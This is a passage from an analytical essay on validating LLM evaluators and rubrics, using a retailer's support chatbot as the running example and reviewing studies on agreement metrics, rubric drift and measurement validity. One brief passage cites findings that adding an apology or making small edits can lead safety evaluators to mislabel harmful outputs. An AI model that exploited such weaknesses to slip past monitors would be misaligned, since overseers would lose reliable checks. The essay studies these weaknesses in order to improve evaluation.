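Later, the chatbot's developers used the rubric to compare models. Their technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, maybe the criterion wasn't important. That reasoning is reasonable when the goal is to tell two models apart, but a criterion can be essential even if nearly every output passes it, as with the retailer's rule about injuries.

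### Whether a rubric is ever final

People's grading criteria depend on the outputs they have seen. Those outputs change whenever someone replaces the model or edits its prompt, or customers start asking about something new. The criteria will then change too, so no rubric is final.

This is too strong if it means every criterion. The 30-day window comes from company policy, and grading more replies won't change it. People's interpretation of such a rule can change, for example whether a link to the policy counts as stating the window, and so can the criteria they wrote in reaction to outputs. Shankar and colleagues say only that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs people observe.

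Shankar and colleagues doubt that drift would stop if people graded for longer than 40 minutes, because their participants were adapting to the model's behaviour, and new behaviour would prompt new changes. They compare this to the courts, where criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. But their study was too short to test this. Rubrics for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) typically stabilised after only two or three rounds of expert review, but those rounds dealt with flaws such as ambiguous wording or two requirements in one criterion, and didn't expose the experts to new kinds of output.

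Criteria may appear settled long before they are, because rare faults may not have appeared yet. If one reply in 500 has a certain fault, someone who grades 20 random replies has about a 4% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 0.04. Grading 100 replies raises the chance to 18%, and it takes about 1,500 to reach 95%. EvalGen makes graders more likely to see some faults by alternating between outputs that its candidate checks flag as suspect and outputs that they don't. But if no check detects a fault, this method doesn't single out the outputs that have it.

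Some apparent drift may also be noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Without telling the participants, they included the same human-written idea in both rounds. The two ratings of this idea agreed only moderately (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). A single person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and there was no significant change in how much weight participants gave to qualities like originality and clarity.

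Zhang and colleagues also tuned an evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea's score had risen by even more, so the apparent gain disappeared after they corrected for this. They conclude that human standards drift. I would be more cautious if the average were the only evidence, since random variation could also explain the rise. Either explanation is a problem for treating one round of grades as a fixed standard.

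The retailer could use the same method and include in each new batch a few replies that staff have already graded. If staff change their verdicts in both directions with no pattern, they are probably just inconsistent. If they all start failing replies that guess at the cause of a fault, they have probably adopted a new criterion.

People who add criteria while grading often seem to be discovering what they wanted all along, rather than changing their minds. If asked beforehand, the head of support would surely have agreed that replies shouldn't blame customers. An *iRULER* participant said that writing a rubric before grading helped clarify what they wanted to evaluate. This explanation fits the proper-noun case less well, because those two participants applied a clear rule and then wanted a different one. It also doesn't fit the IBM practitioners well. When they changed their expected verdicts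 after reading the evaluator's explanations, some may have found a real mistake, while others may simply have been persuaded.

Whether people discover a criterion or change their minds matters little for the first premise, because either way the criterion wasn't written down before they graded. It matters more for the old grades. If the head of support has discovered what she always wanted, her earlier verdicts were mistakes and she should correct them, but if company policy has changed, they were right at the time.

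The proper-noun case also raises the worry that people lower their standards to suit the model. Sometimes a looser criterion is better. If a customer has already printed the returns label, a reply doesn't need to explain how to print it, and the criterion should allow for that. But if half the assistant's replies say "we can usually make an exception" and staff begin to pass them because they are so common, standards have slipped, because nothing about the customers or the policy has changed. A useful test is whether the reason for loosening a criterion would still hold if the model could easily meet the strict version. Someone with authority over the requirement should also approve the change. For refunds, that might be the company's lawyer.

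Teachers face much the same problem. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that instructors often update their marking schemes as they grade to reflect common errors. If the fortieth script uses a valid method that the scheme doesn't mention, the teacher can add it and re-mark the first 39. Few people would call that a lapse, but awarding marks for a wrong answer because most of the class gave it would be one. Without the re-marking, a student's mark would depend on where their script was in the pile. For the retailer, this means regrading old replies after the criteria change and testing the evaluator against the new grades.

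A teacher can finalize the marking scheme for an exam after grading the last script, but the assistant keeps writing new replies, and its supplier may replace the underlying model. So the first premise can hold for unwritten requirements only if the responsible people keep grading samples and revising the criteria, particularly after a model change.

### What automatic rubric writing can replace

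Human grading takes time, and language models can now write fairly detailed rubrics without it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no human grades. It starts with sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and a language model drafts five rubrics for the task. An evaluator then applies every criterion to the samples, and Rubricon calculates each criterion's "strong–weak edge", its pass rate among the stronger model's answers minus its pass rate among the weaker model's. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

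Rubricon next adds criteria in four ways. It takes useful ones from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit requirement in the task. It also generates deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric may overlook, and answers designed to satisfy every criterion, and has a model look for what is wrong or missing. Finally, it deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. It can then repeat the adding and deleting.

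The search for overlooked faults resembles the first form of drift, in which someone sees a new failure and adds a criterion. This search seems to help. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models with Rubricon's rubrics and, separately, with rubrics written by experts. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.364 for Rubricon's initial draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and deletions, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. A small model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also did 4.5% better on physicians' rubrics than one trained on that competing method's rubrics. Still, a correlation of 0.428 leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts.

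The strong–weak edge is also a poor guide to local requirements. Suppose Rubricon samples five replies from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, as it did in the experiments. The stronger model, perhaps because it is more accommodating, promises a late refund in one of its five replies, and the weaker model never does. The refund criterion then has an edge of 4/5 − 3/3 = −0.2, so Rubricon deletes the retailer's most important rule about money. Tkachenko and colleagues also think a rubric should leave out basic criteria that any existing model would pass. This makes sense for ranking models but could remove the rule about injuries.

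Clearer wording doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a model rewrote the parts of rubrics on which five evaluators disagreed most, without using human grades. This could increase consensus among the evaluators, but it didn't detectably change their agreement with experts. In the hashtag case, a model could easily rewrite the rule so that every evaluator interpreted it the same way, but the model would still have to guess whether to list Nike.

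Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics, which they say still takes much less time than writing them from scratch. Other systems involve people earlier. The system in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses its current rubric to predict the comments experts will leave on outputs, then revises the rubric where its predictions differ from the real comments. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts from a product's existing rubric and adds criteria only where experts' critiques expose a gap. This approach seems to suit the retailer, whose head of support could write "don't guess why it broke" beside a reply and leave a model to draft the criterion.

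Models can also write examples to grade before an assistant has any customers. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature added to EvalAssist that generates borderline examples for a criterion. Some of the practitioners interviewed worried about circular testing, in which models are tested on text that models wrote, and one called such data a "copy of a copy". Grading invented replies can help the head of support settle some questions early, but she will need to keep grading real ones after launch so that the rubric reflects what she notices in them.

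## What agreement with human judges shows

Once the retailer's staff have criteria they are willing to use, they need to check the second premise, that an evaluator applies those criteria as they would. The usual test is to have people and the evaluator judge the same outputs separately, then count how often their verdicts match. This agreement rate is easy to calculate, but it can be very misleading when failures are rare, as they should be in any assistant that talks to customers.

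### The retailer's numbers

Suppose the assistant has written 10,000 replies, and staff would say that 200 of them (2%) break a rule. The evaluator flags 90% of those 200 and passes 95% of the other 9,800. For now, assume that staff are right and agree with one another.

| | Breaks a rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags it | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Evaluator passes it | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
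| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the evaluator and staff reach the same verdict, here (180 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 94.9%. An evaluator that passed every reply would have a higher raw agreement, 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement we'd expect if the evaluator and staff each flagged replies at random at their own rates. The evaluator flags 6.7% of replies and staff would flag 2%, so pₑ = 0.067 × 0.02 + 0.933 × 0.98 ≈ 0.916, and kappa is about 0.40. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the evaluator that passes everything.

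Three other measures separate the two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of rule-breaking replies that the evaluator flags (90%), and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes (95%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (180/670, or 27%). Nearly three in four flags are false alarms, even though the evaluator wrongly flags only one in 20 acceptable replies. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 acceptable replies for every rule-breaking one.

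Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the flags are for. If staff read the 670 flagged replies, they find 180 of the 200 bad ones, whereas 670 replies picked at random would contain about 13. If the system blocks every flagged reply automatically, it also blocks 490 good ones. If a dashboard reports the share of flagged replies as the failure rate, it shows 6.7% when the true rate is 2%, although a modest number of human verdicts can correct that estimate.

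The same evaluator can also look much better or worse depending on the test. Suppose its supplier tests it on a set where half the replies break a rule, and it again catches 90% of those and passes 95% of the rest.

| | Live replies (2% bad) | Test set (50% bad) | Passing everything (2% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94.9% | 92.5% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 0% |
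| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | 27% | 95% | none (no flags) |

The supplier could honestly advertise a kappa of 0.85 and a precision of 95%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one mix of replies to another, as long as the bad replies in the test are about as hard to spot as those in real use. Bad replies written specially for the test are often easier or harder to spot.

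Sensitivity is also the hardest figure to measure. A random sample of 500 live replies contains about ten bad ones, and if the evaluator catches nine of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. Staff could grade every flagged reply and a sample of the rest, but the 20 missed replies are spread among 9,330 unflagged ones. If staff grade 300 unflagged replies and find nothing wrong, as many as 1% of all unflagged replies could still be bad. The evaluator would then have missed about 93 replies instead of 20, and its sensitivity would be 66%.

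An overall sensitivity figure, like a benchmark average, can hide failures on rare cases. If 10 of the 200 bad replies fail to hand an injury complaint to staff, an evaluator that misses those 10 and 10 others still has 90% sensitivity. The retailer needs separate figures for each criterion, and it will probably have to write extra test cases for injuries because there are so few real ones.

### Whether the evaluator could replace a person

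Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted standard for how much agreement is enough, such as whether an F1 score of 0.6 is sufficient. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and the retailer's evaluator scores 0.41. They also object that researchers usually compare the evaluator with a majority vote, which hides differences between individual graders. And a score based on how well an evaluator matches human graders can't show that it is better than they are.

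Their test addresses the more practical question of whether using the evaluator is at least as good a choice as recruiting another human grader, given the evaluator's lower cost and greater speed. It requires at least three people to have graded the same 50 to 100 outputs.

The test sets aside one person at a time and compares that person with the evaluator, using the remaining people as the standard. Suppose the head of support, the lawyer and a senior agent have each graded 100 replies. On one reply, the head of support, the lawyer and the evaluator all marked a fail, and the agent marked a pass. With the agent set aside, the evaluator matches both remaining people and the agent matches neither, so the evaluator does better. With the lawyer set aside, the evaluator and the lawyer each match one of the remaining two, so they tie, and the test counts a tie in favour of both.

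For each person set aside, this gives two shares over all 100 replies. ρ_f is the share on which the evaluator did at least as well as the person, and ρ_h is the share on which the person did at least as well as the evaluator. The evaluator beats that person if a statistical test supports ρ_f > ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the evaluator's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human graders are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more. The evaluator passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests. The average of ρ_f across people, which they call the average advantage probability, can then be used to rank several evaluators.

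The study tested six language models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets, each graded by 3 to 13 people. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Adding graded examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking the model to reason step by step or combining several verdicts did not help as much. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better. However, requiring only one of 24 combinations to pass is a generous standard, and anyone who chooses a combination this way should test it again on new outputs.

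The basic test can also be too easy for an application like the retailer's. Suppose an evaluator approves every reply in a random sample of 100, of which two are bad. It ties with every careful member of staff on 98 replies and loses on two, so ρ_f is 0.98 and ρ_h is 1. With an allowance of 0.2, it passes the test easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for such lopsided data. The retailer could also fill its sample with replies that someone already suspects are bad, and run the test separately for each criterion.

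The test is also easy to pass if the human graders barely agree with one another, because the evaluator then only has to beat people who predict their colleagues' verdicts poorly. A pass still shows that another person would have been no better, but the graders' disagreement might be a reason to distrust the criteria.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Unlike the replies discussed so far, some replies have no single correct verdict. Two careful people may disagree about whether "I'm sure we can sort something out for you" promises a refund, and one careful person may think that either reading is fair. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this condition, called rating indeterminacy.

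One study compares two ways of asking for a rating. With forced choice, the grader has to pick one option. With a response set, the grader ticks every option that is reasonable, so the answer can be "pass", "fail" or both. Nearly all existing tests of evaluators use forced choice and treat the most common answer as the correct one.

Forcing people to choose between "pass" and "fail" loses information. Suppose 30% of staff think only "pass" is reasonable for a certain reply, 20% think only "fail" is, and 50% would accept either. If those who would accept either choose "pass" four times in five, the result is 70% pass and 30% fail, even though 70% of staff would have accepted a fail. The result would be the same if 70% of staff accepted only "pass" and 30% accepted only "fail".

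Guerdan and colleagues write this as O = F(Eθ). Here θ is the share of people who would consistently endorse each response set when working carefully, E describes their slips of attention, F describes how they choose when they have to pick one option, and O is what the researcher sees. The model assumes that everybody slips at the same rate and breaks ties in the same way, which is probably not quite true. But it separates three things that raw disagreement mixes together: real differences of interpretation, carelessness, and arbitrary choices people make because they have to pick one option.

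This can lead a company to pick the wrong evaluator. For example, an assistant might write 100 replies to customers with late returns. It clearly promises nothing in 60 of them and clearly promises a refund in 20, and the other 20 could reasonably be read either way. When staff have to choose, they pass all 20 unclear replies.

- Evaluator A gets all 80 clear cases right and flags the unclear ones. It agrees with staff on 80 replies.
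- Evaluator B passes the unclear ones, as staff do, but it also passes 10 of the 20 clear promises. It agrees with staff on 90.

The usual method picks B, which misses half of the clear violations. If staff had ticked every reasonable verdict, they would have ticked all of A's verdicts but only 90 of B's. If the lawyer wants to hold back any reply that could reasonably count as a promise, A flags exactly the 40 replies that qualify, while B flags only 10 of them. If the company would rather let the unclear ones through, A's extra flags are unwanted, and the company has to weigh them against B's misses. Guerdan and colleagues treat such a cut-off as a policy decision, but forced choice hides the need to make it.

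In the paper's experiment, five commercial language models rated the toxicity of text from a public dataset of online comments. The usual method selected an evaluator that performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for indeterminacy. People often disagree about what is toxic, so this gap is probably close to the worst case. I doubt a criterion like "states the 30-day window" would produce a similar gap, but "apologises suitably" might.

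The remedy takes little extra work. Staff can tick both verdicts, or choose a third option reserved for cases where both are reasonable. This option should be separate from "cannot tell", which means that a fact such as the purchase date is missing. If many replies get the third option, the retailer can check whether the criterion is vague or people simply differ about something like tone. The lawyer could fix a vague criterion by deciding what counts as a promise.

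### Evaluators that agree with each other

Human grading is slow, so one alternative is to check whether several AI evaluators agree with one another. If they split over a reply, the criterion may be unclear, and if they all agree, it may be fine. Han and Kim, whose method rewrites the most disputed parts of a rubric without human grades, tested this idea. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and used five evaluators, including Claude Opus 5.5, from three companies.

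Their main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles more than two graders and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. On summaries of news articles, the rewriting raised alpha among the evaluators from 0.58 to about 0.65. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. Alpha was 0.074 higher when the disputed clauses were rewritten than when the random ones were, so targeting the disputed clauses mattered.

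The correlation between the evaluators' scores and the experts' barely changed (by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on chat about general topics, the rewriting produced no clear gain of either kind. On all three datasets, the evaluators agreed slightly less with people when the model had rewritten the disputed clauses than when it had rewritten the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

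Evaluators can agree with each other on an interpretation of a criterion that differs from what people intended. For example, a rewritten hashtag rule can make every evaluator leave out Nike when the user wanted it listed.

The three Claude models in the study agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. Han and Kim caution that the models in the two groups also differ in size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of a shared maker. Still, a retailer shouldn't count the results from three similar models as three independent judgments. It seems sensible for staff to first grade the replies on which evaluators disagree, because a person then decides what the criterion means.

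### Evidence from medicine, law and research

The retailer's criteria are fairly simple. Professional work is a harder test, since it can take years of training just to say what a good output is.

Medicine has the most studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies in which a language model judged outputs for a healthcare task, such as a clinical note, a diagnosis or an answer to a patient. The studies were published between January 2023 and February 2026 and selected from 541 records found in five databases. Among those that reported comparing the evaluator with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially from task to task.

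These results are encouraging, with some reservations. They come only from studies that checked agreement with human judges, and researchers may be less keen to publish an evaluator that failed. The studies also report different statistics, including percent agreement, kappa and correlation, which can't be averaged together. The retailer's evaluator, for example, has 94.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.40. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so an evaluator whose scores correlate perfectly with doctors' may still pass notes that every doctor would fail. A hospital would do better to look for studies of its own task, and then check how rare the dangerous errors were in the sample.

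A small study from Poland is less encouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had language models take the exam that qualifies lawyers to decide public procurement disputes. The exam includes 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour part in which candidates write a judgment on a case. The researchers first tuned their systems on five past exams and found the results satisfactory. On the real exam, the models did acceptably on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the judgment-writing part.

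The official committee and language models both marked the written judgments, and the models' verdicts often differed from the committee's. The usual method gives the evaluator a reference answer to compare with, so this was not simply a test of whether a model could decide the case unaided. The study covered only three target models and one exam, so there were few judgments to mark, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are well behind current models. It therefore can't show how often today's evaluators would mark such judgments wrongly. But Karp and colleagues also point out that a legal decision has to be right in each case, and for any model, being right on average doesn't show that it meets that standard.

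The most recent evidence concerns research, where there are no reference answers and experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others.

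At first, the human judges agreed too little with each other to give a model a clear standard to match. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. They then required a gap of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one confident researcher.

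They estimate that other experts would match these answers 77% of the time. They got this number by drawing a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checking which proposal scored higher. A stricter comparison, using only proposal pairs where the same other researcher had scored both, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' answers 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, because if all 19 models had preferences unrelated to the experts' and to one another's, there would be perhaps a two in five chance that the best of them reached 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was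 allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, so its agreement with the experts was probably not just luck.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the models whose agreement was near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. High general ability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of agreement.

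Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told graders not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, so its difficulty was mostly with the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. An operator could fix errors like these, but only after comparing the evaluator's judgments with people's and looking at where they differ. Graded examples were a less reliable fix because, although they helped some models, the models often used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

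A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. Another commenter wondered whether the models would do better if they could debate each other, as the researchers had. Both complaints are reasonable. The 77% figure measures agreement among fairly junior researchers after a quick read, on pairs chosen because somebody was confident. More careful experts might favour different proposals.

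A more basic difficulty is that a test of agreement counts every departure from the experts as an error, so a model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose marks for it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert. Across eight tasks, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

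The two studies don't contradict each other, because designing experiments and choosing between proposals are different skills. But they show why a low score on *TASTE* doesn't prove bad judgment. When an outcome can be measured, it is usually better to measure it than to rely on agreement with human judges. The retailer can check whether a ticket exists, and a hospital can sometimes find out whether a diagnosis was right. Human judgment is the only standard available for whether a reply is suitably apologetic.

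### What the retailer may conclude from high agreement

Suppose the retailer's staff grade several hundred replies, including plenty of suspect ones, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, and the evaluator does as well on each criterion as another member of staff would. The retailer can then reasonably use the evaluator in place of an extra grader, for replies like those in the sample and criteria worded the same way. For example, the retailer can use it to estimate how many of last month's replies broke the refund rule, or to pick out replies for staff to read. The retailer still can't treat each flag as a finding, because at a precision of 27% any single flag is probably wrong.

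Agreement results apply only to replies like the ones in the sample, and even an improvement in the assistant can make them out of date. If a new model cuts the assistant's failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, while the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 20 out of 10,000 replies now break a rule. The evaluator catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 499 others, so its precision falls from 27% to about 3%, and kappa falls to 0.06. Staff now find one real problem in about 29 flags and may well stop reading them carefully, even though the evaluator is no worse than before. The new model may also fail in ways that weren't in the sample, in which case the old sensitivity no longer applies either.

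Agreement also depends on who the human judges are. In *TASTE* they were ten researchers from two organisations. In a hospital they might be the doctors who had time to take part, and patients might judge the same letter differently. If the retailer's graders are one lawyer and two support agents, the agents can outvote the lawyer on what counts as a refund promise, and an evaluator that matches the majority will follow the agents' view. Calderon and colleagues offer versions of their test for comparing an evaluator with a single expert and for giving weight to minority opinions. The retailer should probably use the single-expert version for the refund criterion, with the lawyer as the expert, and might ask some customers to judge tone.

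High agreement doesn't show that the people were right, either. The returns criteria would mislead the kettle customer about her rights, and if none of the staff had noticed, an evaluator that agreed with them perfectly would have repeated the mistake 10,000 times. High agreement also doesn't show why the verdicts match. If the assistant's bad replies last month were also its longest, an evaluator that relied mostly on length would agree with staff very well, but it would disagree with them about a bad reply that was short, such as one promising a refund.

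## Whether an evaluator measures the intended quality

An evaluator that judges by length can still agree with staff, so agreement alone doesn't establish the second premise. The verdicts also have to depend on the quality the criterion describes. Exam writers face the same problem, since a maths exam full of wordy questions partly measures reading ability. Social scientists developed measurement theory to deal with this problem, and Chehbouni and colleagues apply it to AI evaluators.

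### From a concept to a score

The retailer might start from a broad concept, such as being honest with customers about refunds, which people could understand in several ways. It then needs a precise definition, for example that a reply doesn't lead a customer to expect a refund that company policy rules out. It also needs a scoring procedure, which includes the wording of the criterion, the evaluator model and the rule that turns the model's answer into a pass or fail. The procedure produces a score, such as "fail" for one reply or a 6.7% failure rate for a month of replies.

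Mistakes can occur at every step. The definition above leaves out customers' legal rights over faulty goods. A procedure that searches for the word "refund" would miss "we'll put the money back on your card". The software may also misread the evaluator's answer. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read an evaluator's opening verdict.

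A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the intended quality. Random errors reduce reliability, while consistent errors in one direction reduce validity. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Similarly, an evaluator that passes every reply is perfectly reliable, but its results don't reflect the quality it is meant to measure.

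Some statistics that look like measures of an evaluator's reliability mostly describe the outputs it judged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three that researchers could borrow from exam design. One is KR-20, which is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/σ²)

Here K is the number of criteria, pⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion j, and σ² is the variance of the answers' total scores. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of the ten criteria was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave readable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.7% of them wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect evaluator would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20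 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A retailer whose replies were all about equally good would get a low KR-20 however accurate the evaluator was.

The other two statistics, the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, do not measure the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Even on verdicts with no errors, the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. Livingston-Lewis treats the criteria as a sample from a larger pool and counts variation in which criteria were drawn as error. That makes sense for an exam, which could have used other questions, but the retailer's four criteria are its rules, not a sample of them.

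Zhu recommends reporting error rates against verdicts known to be correct. Claude marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present and 0.1% of the present elements as missing, and 5 of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors. From those figures, a retailer could see that its evaluator is lenient and which lines to rewrite. Zhu also suggests varying the wording of the evaluator's instructions to see how consistent it is. The study used one evaluator and artificial answers, but the point about the statistics doesn't depend on the model.

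### Kinds of validity

Chehbouni and colleagues take their list of seven kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach. Five of them matter most to the retailer.

| Kind | What it requires | How the retailer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The criteria cover every important part of the concept | No criterion requires a reply to tell the customer with the burnt hand to stop using the kettle |
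| Convergent | Scores match other good measurements of the same quality | The evaluator and the lawyer disagree about which replies promise refunds |
| Discriminant | Scores don't depend on other qualities | A polite refund promise passes and a curt one fails |
| Predictive | Scores predict what they ought to predict | Months with high scores bring just as many refund disputes |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Managers chase the pass rate by having the assistant avoid refunds altogether, so customers with valid claims never hear of them |

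The agreement tests in the previous section measure convergent validity. They can't detect a missing criterion, because staff and the evaluator use the same list of criteria.

### Four assumptions behind the use of evaluators

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that people adopted AI evaluators before anyone had properly checked their validity. They find four assumptions in the research: that evaluators can stand in for human judgement, and that they are capable, scalable, and cheap.

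Researchers have tested AI evaluators on SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. The later researchers had evaluators judge summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One team wrote its own definition of fluency, and another gave none. When the evaluators' scores are correlated with the human ratings, the two sets are therefore answers to somewhat different questions. The human ratings are also a weak standard, since a review of twenty years of studies using human ratings found vague instructions and little agreement on what the criteria meant.

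I think human judgement has many of the same faults, so it is unfair to compare evaluators with an ideal. This also means that an evaluator's disagreement with badly instructed raters is little evidence against it. The retailer is in a better position than the researchers because its lawyer can decide what counts as a refund promise, while nobody has the authority to decide what fluency means.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite findings that language models confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Adding an apology to an unsafe text could lead an evaluator to label it harmless, and in one study, small changes to outputs made safety evaluators mislabel up to 100% of harmful outputs. Chehbouni and colleagues also point out that studies of evaluators' explanations had not checked whether the explanations reflect how the model reached its verdict. A plausible explanation gives only face validity,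 meaning the result looks right.

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and some of it from deliberate attacks. Presentation sways people too. The retailer can test an evaluator on thousands of altered replies overnight, which it can't do with the head of support. But a single evaluator has the same blind spot in all 10,000 replies, while six support agents will have somewhat different ones.

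Developers now use related models to write training data, score outputs and run the final test, so a flaw in one step may go unnoticed in all three. Many public tests have also leaked into training data. A retailer can avoid this leakage by testing on its own private replies, but it may not know which models its supplier used for training.

The objections about cost concern effects outside the company. Crowdworkers lose income, models use energy, and a biased evaluator might treat some groups unfairly. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that evaluators are generally cheaper than people and could spare them from reading traumatic material. Without an evaluator, realistically, nobody would check most of the retailer's replies. Lost income and energy use are reasons to hesitate before using an evaluator, but they don't make its verdicts wrong. Unfair treatment would make them wrong, and the retailer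 can test for it by changing customers' names and seeing whether any verdicts change.

### Changing the words and changing the meaning

A valid evaluator should keep its verdict when someone rewords an output, and change it when an edit turns a compliant output into a violation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They focused on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, because small edits can change this. For example, an edit could extend the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to all basins, or remove the word "may".

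Some edits broadened a claim, others made it more certain, and control edits changed only its format, register or word order. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and the evaluators came from neither family. Three people labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that did not. They dropped two kinds of control edit that added words, because people disagreed about whether the additions changed the claim.

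Seven evaluators graded the claims, which came from four domains, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts by setting a cut-off for each evaluator. They calculated two scores:

- S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same.
- R is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changed.

Neither S nor R means much alone, because an evaluator that never changes its verdict gets S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit gets S = 0 and R = 1.

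On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the evaluators correctly ignored about 19 in 20 harmless edits but missed about two in three changes of meaning. The high S is partly built in, because Chen and colleagues set each cut-off to keep S at 0.90 or above so that they could compare R fairly. The finding is therefore the low R, which ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The evaluators did respond to meaning, since their verdicts changed about six times as often after a change of meaning as after a harmless edit (0.319 against 0.055). Some grades may also have moved without crossing the cut-off, but that doesn't help a retailer that acts on verdicts.

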